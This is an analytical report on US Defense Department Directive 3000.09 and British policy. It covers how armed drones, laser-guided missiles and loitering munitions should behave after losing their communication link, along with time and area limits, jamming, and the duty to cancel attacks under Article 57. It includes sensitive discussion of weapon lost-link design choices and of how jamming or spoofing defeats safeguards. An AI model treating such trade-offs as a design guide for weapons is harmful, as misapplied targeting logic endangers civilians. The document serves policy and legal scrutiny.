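The 2023 edition of the directive omits the sentence about lost communications. A semi-autonomous weapon now avoids senior review only if it has no mode designed to work autonomously. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, comments in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that any weapon with an autonomous mode therefore needs a review. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets after losing its link would have such a mode, so the practical result is similar.

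The older wording was still better in one respect, because it made engineers explicitly consider a lost link. Under the 2023 wording, someone has to recognise that a lost-link setting amounts to an autonomous mode. An unintended response, such as a software fault that makes a weapon pick a second target, would fall under the general requirement to minimise failures. The department lists jamming and degraded communications among possible causes of failure.

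### Limits on time and area

The 2023 edition also requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. If it has also lost its link, it cannot get that input and must end the attack.

The 2012 edition limited only the time. Scharre concludes from the added area limit that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But he notes that "sufficient confidence" is a softer standard than the earlier "ensure".

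The directive sets no maximum area or duration. A commander could authorise an attack on one vehicle at one crossroads within two minutes, or an hour-long search of a whole valley. Both have limits, but civilians are much more likely to enter the valley during that hour than the crossroads during those two minutes.

Spoofing could also defeat an area limit, because a weapon with a false position might attack outside the authorised area.

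### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September. No new edition appears to be public as of early October, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary a week after the order, warning that a rapid update could put American and allied personnel at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the department would reduce the danger if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use human judgement.

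The department must by law notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain its reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Outsiders may learn much less, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

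### Britain's policy

Britain's policy is more general. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising a weapon while it operates or setting its limits beforehand.

A lost link ends live supervision but leaves the preset limits in place. A British weapon might therefore be allowed to continue if officials judged that its limits gave people enough control. Under the American policy, it is easier to tell which weapons need senior approval, because that depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the target. British officials have more room to judge each weapon by its surroundings, but their decisions would be harder for an outsider to predict.

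### A Reaper with unfired missiles

A Reaper that has lost its link may circle, return or continue with its missiles on board. Other rules determine which of these it does, because Defense Department Directive 3000.09 governs only the use of force. Under the directive's 2012 edition, the aircraft could not choose a new target and fire on it after losing the link, while a Reaper designed to do so would need senior approval under the 2023 edition.

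Neither edition clearly prohibits a more automated drone from firing at a target its crew selected before the link failed. Selecting a target is different from deciding to fire. A crew might mark a vehicle and then wait for a bus to pass. If the link failed while they waited, a drone that treated the mark as permission to attack could fire while the bus was still nearby. A safer design would require a separate command to fire and would cancel permission to fire when the link failed.

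Regaining the link can also be dangerous, because the aircraft may act on an old command. At Kanoya, a returning uplink restored the pilot's old throttle setting and the Reaper stalled. An old command to fire could do much more harm. Each weapon command should therefore expire after a second or two, so that the aircraft cannot carry it out after an interruption.

If only the return link fails, the crew may still be able to fire without seeing the target. The 2012 rule would not prohibit this, because a person would be choosing the target. The crew would still have to follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, and it is hard to see how they could justify firing at a place that no one was watching.

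### A laser-guided missile in flight

A laser-guided missile steers towards laser light reflected from its target, and the drone that launched the missile often projects the laser. While the link works, the crew can keep the laser on a moving target or, if a civilian appears, try to divert the missile by aiming the laser at empty ground.

Both editions of the directive exclude munitions that an operator guides manually, and give laser-guided weapons as an example. The directive covers an armed drone but not the laser-guided missile it fires, even though losing the drone's link can affect where the missile lands.

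A missile travelling 8 kilometres at an average of 320 metres per second takes 25 seconds to reach its target. If the link fails 5 seconds into the flight, a car moving at 50 km/h could travel about 280 metres before impact, and a pedestrian could walk 30 metres towards the target. A drone with a 15-second timer like the Shadow's would start its lost-link procedure only 5 seconds before impact. If it then turned for home, it could lose sight of the target.

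The designer has to decide what the laser should do in the meantime:

- It could keep tracking the selected target. The missile would probably hit it, but nobody could call off the attack.
- It could stay pointed at fixed coordinates, in which case a moving target might escape and the missile could hit whatever had taken its place.
- It could switch off, leaving the missile without guidance. The missile would still come down somewhere.
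- It could move to a patch of ground that the crew had chosen before firing. This comes closest to cancelling the attack, but only if the missile has enough time to turn and the ground is still empty.

The directive does not settle which of these is right. But if soldiers on the ground or another aircraft are projecting the laser, losing the drone's link may not matter, because they can still see the target and move the spot.

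### A loitering munition with a chosen target

A loitering munition is a small drone with a built-in warhead. It circles until it receives a target, then dives into the target. Because the drone carries its warhead down with it, ending the flight also means deciding where the warhead will land.

If an operator selects a vehicle and the link then fails, the munition may continue to that vehicle under both the 2012 and 2023 editions. The 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon explicitly includes software that homes in on a selected target. If the munition instead diverts to another vehicle of the same type, it is selecting its own target. The 2012 edition forbade this for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, and a weapon designed to do it now needs senior review.

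The difficult case is a munition that loses sight of its target. If the vehicle drives behind a building and a similar one comes out, the software might treat them as the same target, although no person chose the second vehicle. The directive does not specify how certain the identification has to be.

This becomes harder as time passes. A vehicle moving at 60 km/h can travel a kilometre a minute, so it could be anywhere in an area of up to about 13 square kilometres after two minutes and 314 after ten. The directive also classes some missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous. Their operators have to use procedures that maximise the chance that only the selected target is in view when the missile's sensor switches on. Those procedures are much less reliable if the missile arrives ten minutes late.

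A munition's hardware may also give no indication of what it will do after losing its link. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. Such a weapon's default behavior after a lost link could depend on a setting that a unit can change.

### A weapon authorised to search an area

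A weapon that searches an area and picks its own targets is autonomous, even if an officer drew the boundaries and listed the types of vehicle it may attack. American policy allows such weapons. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the policy does not require a "human in the loop", although many people believe it does.

Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent. An approved weapon can keep searching without a link but must stop when it reaches its time or area limit. A loitering munition could then land, fly to a disposal site or dive into empty ground, so its planners need to prepare an emergency route, just as they would for a Reaper.

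Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review because an operator supervises them. The exemption covers defending bases, crewed vehicles and drones against objects such as incoming missiles, but not targeting people. The operator must be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, and a remote operator cannot do that if the link has failed.

The 2023 edition made this problem more likely. As Scharre notes, the older exemption covered only weapons alongside people, who could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The newer one also covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, where nobody may be nearby to do that. It is unclear whether such a weapon should cease fire when its link fails. If it does, an attacker could jam the link and then destroy the undefended vehicle.

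### Jamming the link to stop an attack

The main argument for letting weapons continue an attack after losing the link is that an enemy could otherwise disarm them with a jammer. Suppose jamming cuts the link near the end of 6 attacks out of 10, and every munition that loses its link aborts. An army would have to launch 25 munitions to hit 10 targets, and the other 15 would come down elsewhere with their warheads. Aborting would therefore protect the enemy without removing the danger to civilians.

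Ukrainian and Russian forces already use small attack drones that can keep tracking a target after the pilot has marked it, so jamming over the last few hundred metres may not stop the attack. Planners are also considering more autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the expected advantage of autonomous weapons is that they could operate where communications are degraded or unavailable, but they are not yet in widespread development.

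American targeting doctrine is moving in the same direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes an unpublished revision of the doctrine as saying that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The revision cites the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress in AI. However, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

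### The duty to cancel an attack

The main argument for stopping an attack when the link is lost is that a lawful target can become unlawful after someone chooses it. Soldiers in a truck may surrender, or a bus full of civilians may stop beside it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers this duty part of customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

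Supporters of letting the drone continue can reply that armies have long used weapons they cannot recall, such as artillery shells, and that Article 57 does not ban them. The duty to cancel an attack applies only when a problem "becomes apparent", and a crew without a link may have no way of discovering one.

That reply works for the last few seconds of an attack but is much weaker for a munition that may circle for an hour. Article 57 also requires planners to take all feasible precautions when choosing their weapons and methods. If they expect jamming, they know before launch that they may be unable to call off the attack, so they should shorten the time limit, choose an area without civilians or use a different weapon.

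*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes an attack that went wrong even though people were in control. Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, authorised his men to fire in Afghanistan in 2009 after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He remembers a panicked radio call after the mistake, a kind of warning that an armed drone could not receive after losing its link.

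His case does not show that a person would always make a better decision than software, since he made the wrong one despite having every advantage. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the information. But he opposes letting it make the decision in close ground combat, where a child by the road could be playing, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing.

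Onboard software could instead be allowed to call off an attack but not to choose a new target. Even with no link, a loitering munition might turn away if its camera detected a bus beside the selected truck. This would preserve some of the protection a crew provides, and jamming alone would not stop the attack. An enemy could still exploit it by parking buses next to trucks, and software that failed to recognise a surrender would continue the attack. The attack depends less on the software when less time passes between a person's last view of the target and the impact.
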